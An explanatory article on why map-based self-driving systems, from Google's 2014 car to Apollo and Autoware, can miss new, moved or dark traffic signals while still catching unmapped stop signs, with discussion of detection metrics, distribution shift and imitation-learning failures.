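# Why self-driving vehicles can miss changed traffic signals yet obey new stop signs

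## Signs, signals and the machines that read them

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that software can drive without human help. It relies on cameras and other sensors and, in many designs, on a prior map, which is made in detail before the drive and stores the position and meaning of signals, signs and lanes. At a junction, the vehicle has to obey both traffic signs, which are boards with one constant message such as STOP, and traffic signals, which are sets of lamps that change to tell traffic to stop or go. Roads keep changing after the map is made. In August 2014, the journalist Lee Gomes reported that Google's experimental car would cope far better with a new stop sign than with a new traffic light.

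*Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars* (MIT Technology Review, 2014) drew on limitations that Chris Urmson, the head of Google's car team, had volunteered. If a stop light appeared overnight, the car would not obey it. But Google said its cars could identify almost all unmapped stop signs, because its engineers had added a feature to handle temporary signs at construction sites. At a complicated junction, such as an unmapped four-way stop, the car might still switch to slow, extra cautious driving. Google said that even when its cars missed a sign, they were always watching for traffic, pedestrians and other obstacles.

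The claim about stop signs comes from a correction. Early copies of the article reported that the car also needed its map for stop signs at intersections, and that Bernard Soriano, the California official responsible for autonomous vehicles, had not known of this limitation despite numerous briefings from Google. Google then sent clarifying information, and the editors revised the text and added a note saying so. The claim about signals survived the revision, and Urmson repeated it that autumn. Boing Boing (2014) quoted a second article by Gomes, in Slate, in which Urmson said that the car could run a red light at an unmapped signal because it would not look for one there. That is an admission by the person best placed to make it, whereas the stop-sign claim relies on Google's description of its own product, with no published count to support "almost all".

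Urmson also thought an unmapped signal very unlikely, since a new signal takes long enough to build that Google could add it to the map in time. That is a fair point about permanent signals, but it is weaker for portable ones. Horizon Signal Technologies, which supplies portable signals, told Gomes that it frequently just tows them to roadworks and turns them on. John Leonard, a roboticist at MIT, objected more generally that a single driver will hardly ever meet a newly installed light, but on any given day some driver almost certainly will. Slashdot's *Will the Google Car Turn Out to Be the Apple Newton* reproduced his objection. If, for illustration, each driver had one chance in 100,000 of meeting a new signal today, about ten in a million drivers would meet one, and the chance that none of them did would be roughly 1 in 22,000.

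### One board, many lamps

Stop signs vary little. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets national standards for signs and signals in its Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices. FHWA's *Chapter 2B. Regulatory Signs, Barricades, and Gates* (2023) bars secondary wording on the face of a stop sign and bars agencies from displaying the sign on an electronic message board. Portable stop signs are lawful only in emergencies and temporary traffic control zones, the setting Google built its detector for.

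When every approach to a junction has a stop sign, each sign has a small ALL-WAY plaque below it. Software that recognizes the octagon but misses the plaque can stop the car, but doesn't have enough information to tell whether cross traffic will stop too. That may be part of why Google's car became so cautious at an unmapped four-way stop.

Traffic signals vary in appearance. *Chapter 4E* (2026) of the federal manual's California edition, published by the state transport department, Caltrans, normally requires three, four or five lamp sections in a signal face, the unit that drivers on one approach see. The sections may be arranged vertically or horizontally, and some vertical faces include side-by-side clusters. The chapter gives an order for twelve kinds of section in vertical faces, from a circular red at the top to a right-turn green arrow at the bottom. A single section may also alternate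 between a green arrow and a yellow one.

The meaning of a signal's colour depends on the lamp's shape and whether it is steady or flashing. Under the federal manual's *Chapter 4A. General*, a driver facing a steady circular red may turn right after stopping unless a sign forbids it, but a driver facing a steady red arrow may make that turn only if a sign allows it. A flashing red works like a stop sign. A flashing yellow lets traffic enter the intersection with caution. A flashing green has no meaning, so agencies may not use it.

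A self-driving vehicle must also work out which signals and signs apply to its own lane and intended path, a property engineers call relevance. *TLD-READY* (2024), a study of traffic-light detection, notes that several signals for different lanes are often in view at once and describes matching them to the vehicle as an often neglected part of the work. Caltrans' *Chapter 5B* (2026), which covers road equipment for automated vehicles, advises agencies to tie each sign clearly to its lane or road, for instance where parallel roads have different speed limits. It also warns that a circular green directly over a compulsory turn lane can be harder for automated systems to recognise as the signal for that turn.

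### From the lamp to the brake

To obey a sign or signal, a vehicle has to find it, read its type or state, decide whether it is relevant, apply the traffic rule and act. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide signal reading into similar stages in *One Perception, All Maneuvers*. They observe that engineers commonly treat the stages separately, then join the results with map data or handwritten rules. Trained networks, software that engineers fit to labelled examples instead of programming line by line, handle much of the remaining work.

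Self-driving vehicles find signs and signals mainly with cameras. Signs and signals are small and convey their meaning through colours and symbols, so laser scanners and radar usually supply only supporting evidence, according to the survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026). A trained network can search the whole camera image for anything that resembles a signal, or the software can take the signal's position from the prior map and look only there, which makes a small, distant lamp much easier to pick out. Google's 2014 car relied on its map for the presence of a signal, then used its cameras to read the colour. Its sensors could search for stop signs without the map, and the signs' fixed shape made them easier to find.

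Reading a traffic light's colour can be simple once the software has located the lamp. The program behind *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, takes the pixels inside the light's outline, keeps the bright ones, and checks whether enough of them fall within a preset range of hues for red, yellow or green. It agreed with human labels on 97.81% of 11,318 lights, and yellow caused most of the errors. But each light came with its outline already drawn, so the figure doesn't reflect the difficulty of finding one. Colour can also be harder to read on the road. In 2014, Urmson's team was still trying to stop the sun from blinding the cameras when it was directly behind a light.

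Self-driving systems still rely on maps to determine which traffic light applies to the vehicle. *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a trained network that finds lights and reads their state in real time on a chip inside the vehicle. The network cannot tell which light governs the vehicle's lane, so the system also uses a detailed map. The map supplies the real-world position of the right light, and the software uses the vehicle's position and orientation to project that point into the camera image.

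This projection is a common method, according to the literature review in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025). Some developers have replaced the map with a rule of thumb, such as obeying the largest and topmost light in view, but such rules often fail at complex intersections. A modern network may well detect a new light, but the vehicle's map can still lack the entry that ties the light to a lane.

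The software then applies a traffic rule, which programmers often write by hand, such as stopping when the signal for the movement ahead is red. In the benchmark that Zou and colleagues built, a direction of travel with no reliably linked signal gets the label "none", which counts as permission to go. That is sensible for the many right turns that have no signal of their own, but it also means that the software treats a missed signal as if it did not exist, as with Google's car at its unmapped light. Missing a stop sign has the same effect, so the advantage of signs is that the software rarely misses them.

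Zou and colleagues therefore count two errors separately. A "false-go" means answering "go" when the right answer is "stop", and a "false-stop" is the reverse. Their network predicts an answer for each of four manoeuvres from one front-camera image and doesn't need a precise lane map while driving. On one part of the benchmark, it gave the right answer 93.6% of the time, but it wrongly answered "go" for 13.7% of the directions in which the vehicle should have stopped. The overall score looks better because "go" is the right answer so often.

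Finally, the planning software decides how the car moves, based on the permission, the route, the lane layout and other road users. Google's 2014 safety argument concerns this step, since a car that has missed a sign can still brake for whatever its sensors detect. That gives some protection against a collision, but it will not make the car stop at a red light on an empty road.

### Measuring how well a machine reads

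A detector's detection rate, which research papers call "recall", is the share of real lights or signs that it finds. Its precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Suppose a car passes 100 stop signs and its detector reports 90, of which 81 are real and nine are red advertisements. The detection rate is 81% and the precision is 90%. Google's "almost all" referred to the detection rate. It did not cover how often the car stopped for signs that were not there, and needless braking can also be dangerous.

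Each figure holds only for roads like those where it was measured. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a system and what the system encounters in use. A network trained only on vertical signals, with red at the top, encounters one in a town with horizontal signals, where red is on the left.

Caltrans' *Chapter 5A* (2026) describes driving automation's "lack of tolerance" for non-uniform signs and signals as a limiting factor. It also mentions difficulties with various signal types, temporary devices and flaggers (workers who direct traffic by hand at roadworks). The statement is weak evidence about the best vehicles now on the road because it covers everything from driver assistance to fully driverless cars, gives no error rates, and comes from a manual that California adapted from a 2023 federal edition.

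The same chapter defines the operational design domain as the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, including limits of place, weather and time of day. In 2014, the domain of Google's car was, in effect, a few thousand miles of mapped road without snow or heavy rain. If a new signal went up overnight on one of those roads, the road would still formally be within the domain, but the car's map would no longer match the road.

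### Eight ways a junction can change

A new signal is only one case. Signs and signals can depart from what a system's builders recorded or expected in at least these ways:

- New: a crew puts up a sign or signal where none stood before, permanently or for a few days of roadworks.
- Removed: a device has gone, but the prior map still contains it. The vehicle may then stop for no visible reason or search for a lamp that no longer exists.
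- Moved: a signal shifts, say, from a roadside post to an overhead arm, and the mapped position now points at empty air.
- Re-lamped: the signal stays where it was and its display changes. An agency might replace a circular green with a flashing yellow arrow for turning traffic, a display that Caltrans encourages for automated vehicles. New LED lamps can matter too, because their refresh rate affects how consistently a camera detects them.
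- Flashing: a red lamp that flashes asks for a stop and then lets the driver proceed when the way is clear. In a single camera image it looks either steadily red or unlit, so the software has to compare images over time.
- Dark: no lamp is lit, usually because power has failed. Agencies sometimes bring out folding stop signs during a power cut, and the vehicle then meets a stop sign at a junction that its map lists as signalled.
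- Covered: Caltrans' *Chapter 4D* (2026) requires agencies to cover, turn or take down the faces of a signal that is not in operation, for example before it enters service. Drivers should ignore a covered signal. To a camera it may look much like a dark one, which they should not ignore.
- Overruled by a person: a police officer or flagger directs traffic by hand, whatever the lamps and boards show. Google's 2014 car detected pedestrians only as moving, column-shaped blurs, and Urmson agreed that it could not have spotted an officer at the roadside waving for traffic to stop.

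## How mapped systems read signals, and what happens when one changes

*Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (Fairfield and Urmson, 2011) describes how Google's cars recorded the position of each signal in advance and later used that record to read its colour. This method helps to explain why Google's car would not look for an unmapped light, as Urmson told reporters three years later. Google also patented the method, and the patent, *Traffic signal mapping and detection* (Google Patents), gives many of the working settings.

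### Building a map of lights

Mapping starts with a person driving a camera car through the junctions. The car carries satellite, inertial and laser positioning equipment, so the engineers know where the camera was and which way it pointed for each image. They set the exposure low enough that bright green LED lamps do not wash out, so the images are rather dark even by day. They wanted the camera to detect a signal from 150 metres away, which leaves a reasonable braking distance at 55 miles per hour.

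The software discards images that weren't taken near a junction. In the rest, it looks for bright red, yellow and green blobs of about the right size and proportions for a lamp. Some of these will be tail lights or other coloured objects, and a single image doesn't show how far away a blob is, so the software needs to find the same signal in at least two images.

That is harder than it sounds when the camera takes only about four images a second, because a signal can shift a long way between one image and the next. The software first guesses the distance from the signal's apparent size. If a signal with real width w appears w′ pixels wide, and the camera's focal length is f pixels, the distance is

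d = f × w / w′

With a focal length of 4,000 pixels, for instance, a housing 0.35 metres wide that spans 14 pixels is about 100 metres away. The software uses this estimate and the car's own movement to predict where the signal should appear in the next image. If a blob in that image lies close to the predicted point, the software links it to the first one. A tail light will often fail this test because it isn't the size the formula assumes, which makes the predicted position wrong.

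Each linked blob defines a line from the camera towards the signal, and lines from two or more places fix the signal's position in three dimensions. Small errors keep the lines from meeting exactly, so the software finds the point that fits them best. Let X be the signal's position, Pᵢ the matrix that projects points into image i, and xᵢ the direction in which the blob appears. If every measurement were exact, xᵢ and PᵢX would point the same way and their cross product would be zero. Stacking that condition for n images gives the linear equations AX = 0, where A has 3n rows and four columns. The software takes the solution that corresponds to A's smallest singular value, which comes closest to satisfying all the equations.

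The map must also record which routes through the junction each light controls. Simple rules estimate this from the direction the light faces and the average width of the junction, and a person then checks the result. The patent describes this check as particularly necessary at complex junctions with many lanes. Google's cars did not have to work out which lights applied to them while driving, because people had already settled that in the map.

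Fairfield and Urmson mapped more than 4,000 lights this way. Their automatic pipeline missed between 1% and 5% of lights, so a map of 4,000 real lights would lack 40 to 200 of them unless a person found and added them. A missing light affects the car in the same way as a signal installed after the map was made, even though the road hasn't changed.

### Reading a light from the map

As the car approaches a junction, the software uses the car's position and the map to select the traffic lights that should soon be visible. It projects each one into the camera image as a rectangle, then triples the rectangle's width and height to allow for errors in the map and the car's position.

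Inside each rectangle, the software searches for red, yellow and green blobs of a suitable size. If it finds several, it can choose the highest, because an orange pedestrian light often sits just below the green light for vehicles. The map also records the signal's shape and layout, which helps the software tell a round green light from a green arrow.

If the search finds nothing, the software assumes the light is yellow. According to the patent, slowing down on the way to a junction is almost always safe, and it gives the camera time to take more images. To enter the junction, the car needs to detect at least one green light and no red or yellow ones in the rectangles for its route. Junctions often have several lights showing the same signal, so one visible green can be enough when a lorry hides another.

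According to Google Patents, on a 32-kilometre test drive along urban streets and highways, 856 of the detector's 859 reports were correct (a precision of just over 99%), but it missed 527 of the 1,383 labelled examples (a detection rate of 62%).

The detector misses 38% of lights in individual images, but the car gets several chances to detect a light at every junction. If each miss were independent, the chance of missing a light in five images running would be 0.38⁵, or about 0.8%. In practice the misses will cluster, because a lorry or a low sun can hide a light for several seconds. The high precision is more reassuring, since the worst error would be to report a green light that isn't there. But the labelled examples left out yellow lights. The detector also searched only where the map predicted a signal, so neither figure measures how the car would behave at an unmapped one.

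### Stanford's lights and stop signs

Like Google's system, Stanford University's research car, Junior, relied on a map. *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving* (Levinson, Askeland and colleagues, 2011) describes how the car handled signalled intersections in real traffic. The software started with a list of known light positions and projected a search area for each one into the camera image. It compared that area with a template of a traffic light, added up the evidence over successive images and read the colour at the most likely spot. Combining several lights at one junction made it less likely that a single hidden or extra light would cause an error. But a light missing from the list would never get a search area.

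The same team's work on signs helps explain why Google could treat stop signs differently. Autonomous vehicles at the time generally depended on hand-made maps for signs too, and the Stanford researchers wanted to automate the mapping. Their program divided the laser scanner's view into one-metre squares, collected points from 30 consecutive scans and looked for the pattern of a board on a post. A second program then checked whether the outline matched a stop sign. Because the size of a stop sign is known, the program could search for its edges directly, even from the side or from behind. Seeing the backs of the other signs at an intersection can also help a car tell a two-way stop from a four-way stop.

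A laser can identify a stop sign by its shape, without a map, but it cannot read a traffic signal this way because the signal's meaning depends on the colour of the lit lamp. Even for stop signs, the Stanford detector had a precision of 89%, so roughly one in nine of its detections was wrong. That was accurate enough to save mapmakers a lot of work, but a car that braked for every detection would have made many needless stops. Google published no comparable account of its detector for temporary stop signs, which may have worked quite differently.

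### Does the design fail safely?

Fairfield and Urmson argued that their design usually fails safely, because a car that cannot detect an expected light slows down. This holds for most lights in the map. If the camera misses a red light, the software treats it as yellow and keeps the car out of the junction because it has not detected a green. If the missed light was green, the car is delayed needlessly.

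Lights that the map tags as "dim" are an exception, because the software assumes they are green. The tag presumably exists because faint green lamps disappear in such dark images, and the car would otherwise hesitate at each one. But if the red lamp on the same signal is also hard to see, the car could run a red light, so the design's safety depends on how carefully people apply the tag.

The yellow default doesn't help with an unmapped light, because it applies only after the software has searched for a light and failed to find it. If the map has no entry for a light, the software doesn't predict where it will appear in the camera image, search for it there or slow down for it. The car can then run a red light without recording an error, because the software found every light on its map.

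A signal that has moved falls between these two cases. If its housing is 0.35 metres wide, a search rectangle three times as wide covers 1.05 metres, or about 0.5 metres to each side of the expected centre. Driving closer doesn't help, because the rectangle and the housing grow in the image at the same rate. If a road crew moves the signal two metres sideways, its nearest edge is about 1.8 metres from the expected centre, outside the search area. The camera may have a clear view of a green light while the software searches the empty space beside it, and the car slows as if the light were yellow.

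If the crew moved only one of three signal heads for the same movement, the car could still get a green from the other two. It would have no usable signal if the crew moved all three onto a new overhead arm.

### Working through the other changes

The 2011 rules are simple enough to apply to other kinds of changes at a junction. The results below are inferences from the published method, and Google's engineers may have added safeguards they did not describe.

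At a junction that gains its first signal, the car would drive through whatever the light showed, braking only for other traffic. If the signal replaced a stop sign that was still in the map, the car might stop at the line and then drive through a red light. If a new turn arrow were added beside lights already in the map, the car could keep obeying the old circular green while the arrow for its own turn showed red.

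Removing a signal has the opposite effect. The map still shows a light, but the car can't find one, so it slows and then waits for a green that never comes. Drivers behind it would see no reason for the stop, which creates a risk of collision.

A dark or covered signal would produce the same result, because the software searches for coloured light and would find none. This complicates Urmson's plan to add new signals to the map while crews were still building them. Google's cars would stop for covered lamps that other drivers rightly ignore if it added a signal too early, and would run the light if it added one too late. The map would need to record when the signal enters service, and someone would have to update that date if the work ran late.

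Flashing lights would also tend to hold the car up. At four images a second, the camera would catch a flashing lamp lit in some images and unlit in others. The software defaults to yellow when no lamp appears lit, so it would read a flashing red as a mix of red and yellow, and a flashing yellow as yellow throughout. Because the car needs a green to proceed, it could wait indefinitely at a flashing red after making the required stop. It could also stop at a flashing yellow, where the law lets traffic continue with caution.

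New lamps in an old position could cause either kind of mistake. If an agency replaced a round green with a flashing yellow arrow, turning cars would wait too long. But if it installed a green right-turn arrow where the map still listed a round green, the software could treat the arrow as permission to drive straight.

The published method does not account for police officers directing traffic. If an officer waved traffic through a red light, the car would not respond. An officer holding traffic back at a green light would be in more danger, because the car's rule would allow it to go. Only the car's ability to detect and avoid people would then protect the officer and the crossing traffic.

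### What later software kept

Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, used the same basic approach. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception* describes version 2.0, an early release. The software checked the map for lights ahead, projected the four corners of each one into the camera image and searched a larger area around them. It used a telephoto camera for distant lights and a wide-angle camera for lights that were close or off to one side. It used a trained neural network instead of Google's search for coloured blobs.

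Apollo's developers enlarged the search area because the projected position was "not completely reliable", and showed a photograph in which the projected box lay some way from the real light. A light can move further and still fall within a larger area, but that area can include more lights than expected from the map. The software then had to choose among them by the network's confidence and by how well their position and shape matched the map.

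If the network found no light in the area, Apollo marked the light's state as "unknown". If it found a light but could not classify it with enough confidence, Apollo marked it as "black", which could mean a dark signal or just a poor image. Because flashing or shadow can cause a brief failure, the software could replace either label with an earlier, definite result. But this could also briefly hide a real change. If the power failed just after a light turned green, the software might keep reporting green until the saved result expired.

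Apollo also treated any yellow that followed a red as red until a green appeared. The developers chose this for safety, because ordinary signals there go from green to yellow to red. At a turn signal that changes from a red arrow to a flashing yellow one, Apollo would have waited for a green, even though the flashing yellow arrow lets drivers turn when there is a gap in traffic. A rule based on the usual order of colours can fail when an agency introduces a new display, even if the camera reads every colour correctly.

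Autoware, another open-source system, documents its use of the map in more detail. According to Autoware's *Traffic light*, a mapmaker has to enter the three-dimensional position of each signal's bottom edge, the size of its housing, and the colour and any arrow direction of each lamp, then link the signal to a stop line and a lane. If the entry for a light has no subtype, a short tag that describes its kind, the detector that works from the map skips that light, even if its position on the map is correct.

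Autoware's default settings also affect how far a light can move before the search misses it. The operator can set how much error to expect in the camera's angle and the light's position. The defaults allow a total of one degree sideways for the angle and half a metre in width for the position. If the software splits these allowances evenly between left and right, the search area extends past each side of the housing by 0.25 metres plus half a degree, or about 0.7 metres at a distance of 50 metres and 1.8 metres at 180 metres.

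The centre of the signal that moved two metres would therefore lie just inside the search area when the car was more than about 180 metres away, and outside it once the car came closer. The software might read the light correctly from a distance and then lose it on the approach, when the reading matters most.

The car's next move depends on its planning software, and Autoware's documents are inconsistent about what that should be. According to Autoware's *Traffic Light*, the software treats a mapped light it has never found as permission to pass, and a light it found and then lost as a stop. Under these rules, the car would stop for the moved signal if the camera had read it from far away, but would go if the camera had never read it.

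Autoware's *Behavior Velocity Planner* gives a more cautious rule for real driving, which is to stop when information about a light is missing. If the real car follows this second document, it handles an unseen mapped light much as Google's did in 2011, but if it follows the first, it does the opposite. Anyone adapting the software would need to check the code and test the vehicle. A simulated drive wouldn't settle the question, because the simulator setting lets the car go when the information is missing.

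Neither document covers a traffic light that is missing from the map. The traffic-light module activates only when the map shows a light for the car's lane, so even the stricter rule, to stop when information is missing, can't apply to an unmapped light.

Better detection alone doesn't remove this dependence on the map. Another Autoware component selects the lights found by a neural network that match positions predicted from the map, then gives each one the identity of its map entry. Even if the network detected a newly installed signal perfectly, this component would have no entry to match it with.

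### Rare for a driver, common for a fleet

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, says its cars can notice when a road differs from the map. On a help page for riders, it lists traffic lights among the mapped features and says the cars may adjust to unexpected changes. According to an earlier explanation by Waymo (2020), the software compares live sensor data with the stored map, and a car that detects a change can reroute itself and alert the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. If the change is lasting, the company then updates the map.

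Waymo's examples of lasting changes were a new crosswalk, an extra lane and a new travel restriction, but not a new traffic signal. The company gave no figure for how many changes its cars detect. In a 2026 recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, it acknowledged that its vehicles might enter freeway construction zones at speed, in some cases because they failed to recognise them. A general ability to detect changes therefore does not guarantee that the cars will detect every kind, including temporary ones such as roadworks. The notice does not show that they would miss a new traffic light, though, because freeway roadworks are a different problem from a signal at a junction.

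How much an undetected signal matters depends partly on how often cars meet one. Urmson called such encounters very unlikely, while Leonard pointed out that somebody would have one on almost any day. They were counting different things, and a company that runs a large fleet has to use Leonard's count. Suppose that a fleet provides 500,000 rides a week and that one ride in a million meets an unmapped signal. The chance of at least one encounter in a given week is

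1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^500,000 ≈ 39%

Over a year, the fleet would have about 26 encounters on average. If the true rate were ten times lower, the chance of an encounter in a given week would fall to about 5%, but the chance of at least one in a year would still be about 93%. The rate of one in a million is an assumption. Neither Urmson nor his critics published a measured rate, and the true rate would vary with the amount of roadwork in a city and how quickly the company updated its maps.

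An encounter also may not lead to a violation, let alone a crash. The light may be green when the car arrives, or the car may stop because the vehicle ahead has stopped. But the calculation assumes that encounters are spread evenly over the year, which is unlikely. Dozens of robotaxis could encounter a portable signal on a busy street the first morning it is in place.

Sharing information between cars therefore makes a large difference. If the first car recognises the new signal and alerts the others, the fleet has one risky encounter instead of dozens. But the first car has to detect the signal without help from the map. If it detects nothing unusual, it sends no report, and the next car arrives with the same outdated map.

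### Detecting that the map is wrong

A fleet should be able to report a missing signal fairly easily. The software already searches for every mapped light, so an operator can count how often the search fails. One failure may only mean that a lorry blocked the view. If twenty cars in a row find nothing at the same spot, the map probably needs checking.

Finding an added signal is harder because the software has to look where the map shows no signal. Much of the published research on map changes has dealt with road markings instead. For *Trust, but Verify* (2021), John Lambert and James Hays assembled about 1,000 recorded drives from six North American cities. Around 200 of the drives passed places where the road no longer matched the map. Real changes were too scarce to train a network on, so they altered maps and trained networks on the mismatches. These networks could also detect real changes,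 which suggests that developers don't need to wait for thousands of roads to change. But the changes were to things like crosswalks and lane markings, so the results don't show how reliably a car would notice a new signal.

*RTMap* (2025) describes a system that combines observations from repeated drives into a shared map and looks for changes while the car is moving. It too focuses on road structure. A lane marking stays in view for many metres, and several cars can confirm its position over time, but a new signal is a small overhead object, and the first car may have only a few seconds to find it and act.

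Searching the whole image for lights increases the chance of false detections, while relying on exact positions requires expensive maps and positioning equipment, as Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015) noted in *Exploiting 3D Semantic Scene Priors for Online Traffic Light Interpretation*. They proposed a compromise that uses knowledge of the scene to treat some locations as more likely than others, without limiting the search to one small box. Such a system could give a light in an unexpected place a low starting probability and still accept it if the visual evidence was strong enough.

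In an online design discussion, one of Autoware's developers proposed a similar change to its software. The detector would receive the whole image, so that it could find newly installed lights and temporary ones at roadworks. The software would use the map only to help decide whether a light applied to the car. It would also depend less on accurate search areas, which had proved unreliable in practice. The developer posting as JWhitleyWork accepted the plan as an initial blueprint in *Generalized Traffic Light Classification Architecture*.

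JWhitleyWork objected to removing the map entirely, arguing that vision alone could not establish which light applied to the car's lane. The same problem limits how well whole-image detection can handle a new signal. A cautious car could stop for any red light missing from its map, but it would then also stop for red lights that controlled a neighbouring turn lane or a parallel road. Engineers would have to decide how many needless stops to accept for each real signal the car caught.

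## Why trained recognisers and written rules fail on unfamiliar roads

A car that searches the whole camera image can find a new signal, but only if its recogniser works on roads unlike those in its training data. Engineers often split one collection of images at random, train the network on one part and test it on the other. Such tests often overestimate how well the network will do on real roads, as Zhao and colleagues warn in their survey of road infrastructure.

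### Four kinds of distribution shift

A sign or signal can look different but keep the same meaning, as with horizontal signals and flickering LED lamps. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained on signs from one region often do much worse in another, even on signs of nominally the same type. More varied training images can help.

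How often a vehicle encounters a particular kind of sign or signal can also change. Dark signals are rare on an ordinary day, but a power cut can make them the most common kind in a district. A network trained on ordinary days may treat an unlit lamp as a poor image of a lit one, which is usually right except during a power cut.

Sometimes a network fails because the correct label isn't among those it can output. GTSRB, a well-known collection of German road signs, has 43 classes, while the worldwide collection that Zhao, Qi and their co-workers assembled has 454. A network trained only on GTSRB has no correct label for most of the classes in the worldwide collection. Similarly, a network that can output only "red", "yellow" or "green" can't correctly label a flashing yellow arrow.

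Finally, the same signal can have different meanings in different places. In New York City, unlike in most of the United States, drivers may turn right on a steady red circle only where a sign permits it. Images from the two places can be identical, so training on more of them won't help. The software has to know where the car is and which rule applies there.

If x is the image and y the correct label, a new appearance changes P(x | y) and a new frequency changes P(y). A new class adds a value of y absent from the training data. A new meaning changes the correct y for the same x.

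### A fixed list of answers

A standard classifier computes a score z for each class on its list, then converts the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities always add up to 100%, whatever the picture shows. Suppose a network has only three classes, red, yellow and green, and gives them scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 for a picture of a tram signal showing a white bar. It will assign red a probability of 73%. If all three scores were ten points lower because the picture looked like none of the classes, the probability of red would still be 73%, since only the differences between scores affect the result.

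*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes an alternative called open-set recognition, in which the software must name known classes correctly and reject everything else. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) formally defines the training data as having classes 1 to K, with one more class, K + 1, for anything unknown that appears in use. This is difficult because developers can't collect examples of everything that belongs in class K + 1. One method in the survey checks the network's internal activity just before it classifies an image, and rejects the image if that activity is far from the usual pattern for every known class.

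Training recognisers to be more accurate on familiar signals may also help them reject unfamiliar ones. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks that were more accurate on known classes were also better at rejecting unknown ones. But an unfamiliar signal can look very much like a familiar one. A single image doesn't show whether a yellow arrow is flashing or steady, so it contains nothing unusual for the recogniser to reject.

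Many systems also have a detector that first separates possible devices from the background. If the detector mistakes an unfamiliar device for background, the classifier never receives it. Even when the software labels a device as unknown, the car still has to decide whether to stop.

### What an average hides

Suppose, for illustration, that a recogniser reads 99% of common layouts correctly but only 60% of rare ones. If rare layouts make up a share r of all cases, the overall accuracy is

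(1 − r) × 99% + r × 60%

The recogniser gets four in ten rare layouts wrong, but its overall accuracy is still 98.6% when rare layouts are 1% of cases and 95.1% when they are 10%. At 10%, rare layouts account for 82% of the errors.

Overall accuracy can improve while accuracy on rare layouts gets worse. If 1% of layouts are rare, raising accuracy on common layouts to 99.5% while letting it fall to 40% on rare ones would increase overall accuracy from 98.6% to 98.9%.

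Zhao and colleagues' survey includes balanced accuracy, a measure that gives every class the same weight however common it is. For the two groups of layouts in the original example, balanced accuracy would be 79.5%. One weakness is that a few wrongly labelled images can greatly change the score of a rare class.

Overall driving scores can hide red-light violations. *DriveZero* (2026) added a training reward for obeying red lights. The violation rate fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six overall scores on the nuPlan driving benchmark also fell. The benchmark doesn't count red-light violations, so a developer who looked only at its scores would have rejected the version with fewer violations.

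Some tests barely include traffic lights. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that the driving simulator HUGSIM has no traffic-light states and that another simulator, AlpaSim, maps lights in only 10 of its 433 scenes. In a third simulated test, Odyssey, the driving models tested ran 32% to 59% of the red lights they met. These percentages are rough because each model made only one run, with a reported count of about 60 lights, but even the lowest is far too high for a public road.

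### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A network can do well on a test by relying on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this a shortcut. A network trained mostly on pictures of cows in fields may learn to recognise the grass, then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

A small network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions and not what they looked like.

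Vertical traffic lights offer a similar shortcut. Red is always at the top, so a network could learn the position of the lit lamp and largely ignore its colour. It would pass every test on vertical signals but could fail in a town with horizontal ones. More images of vertical signals wouldn't expose the mistake. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets usually contain shortcuts of this kind.

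*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a shortcut that a planning network learned for simulated roadworks. The network received a list of nearby objects instead of camera images, so the researchers could move or delete objects individually. When they deleted the cones behind a roadworks sign, the network no longer steered around the obstacle, although the sign was still there. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the network swerved as if its own lane were blocked. The simulator's roadworks all look much alike, so a network trained on real roads might not learn this particular shortcut.

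### Causal confusion

Developers often train driving networks by imitation, using recordings of a drive to teach the network to predict what the driver did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how the network can mistake an effect of the driver's action for its cause.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a network trained on driving recordings in which the camera view includes a dashboard lamp that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the lamp is on. On the road, the lamp stays off until the car brakes, so the network doesn't start braking. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network has to learn from a pedestrian in front of the car instead, and it drives better despite having less information.

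The car ahead can mislead a network in the same way at a traffic light. In recordings, drivers often move off just after the car in front, so that car's movement is a good predictor of when they will go. A network that learns this cue may follow another car through a light that has just turned red, or start moving when that car makes a legal right turn on red. At a new signal with no car in front, the cue is missing.

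Ordinary tests can miss this because they also use recordings of human driving, where the cue and the real cause occur together. Once the network is driving, its own actions affect what happens next, and the cue and the cause may no longer occur together. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared two networks that differed only in whether they received the car's recent path. The network given the path predicted human driving better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions.

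Red lights create another misleading pattern. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds and the car records ten images a second. For 299 of the 300 images, the correct prediction is the same action as before. A network that always repeats the last action would be right 99.7% of the time but would never leave the junction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

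In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues saw a similar fault in simulation, where cars that had stopped had trouble starting again. They also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it would rely less on the speed reading. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) examined 50 simulated runs in which a later network still got stuck at lights. In 56% of the cases where the car was stuck at a green light, the closest matches to the image feature that the network weighted most contained a red light, so the network may have misread the light in those cases instead of simply copying its last action.

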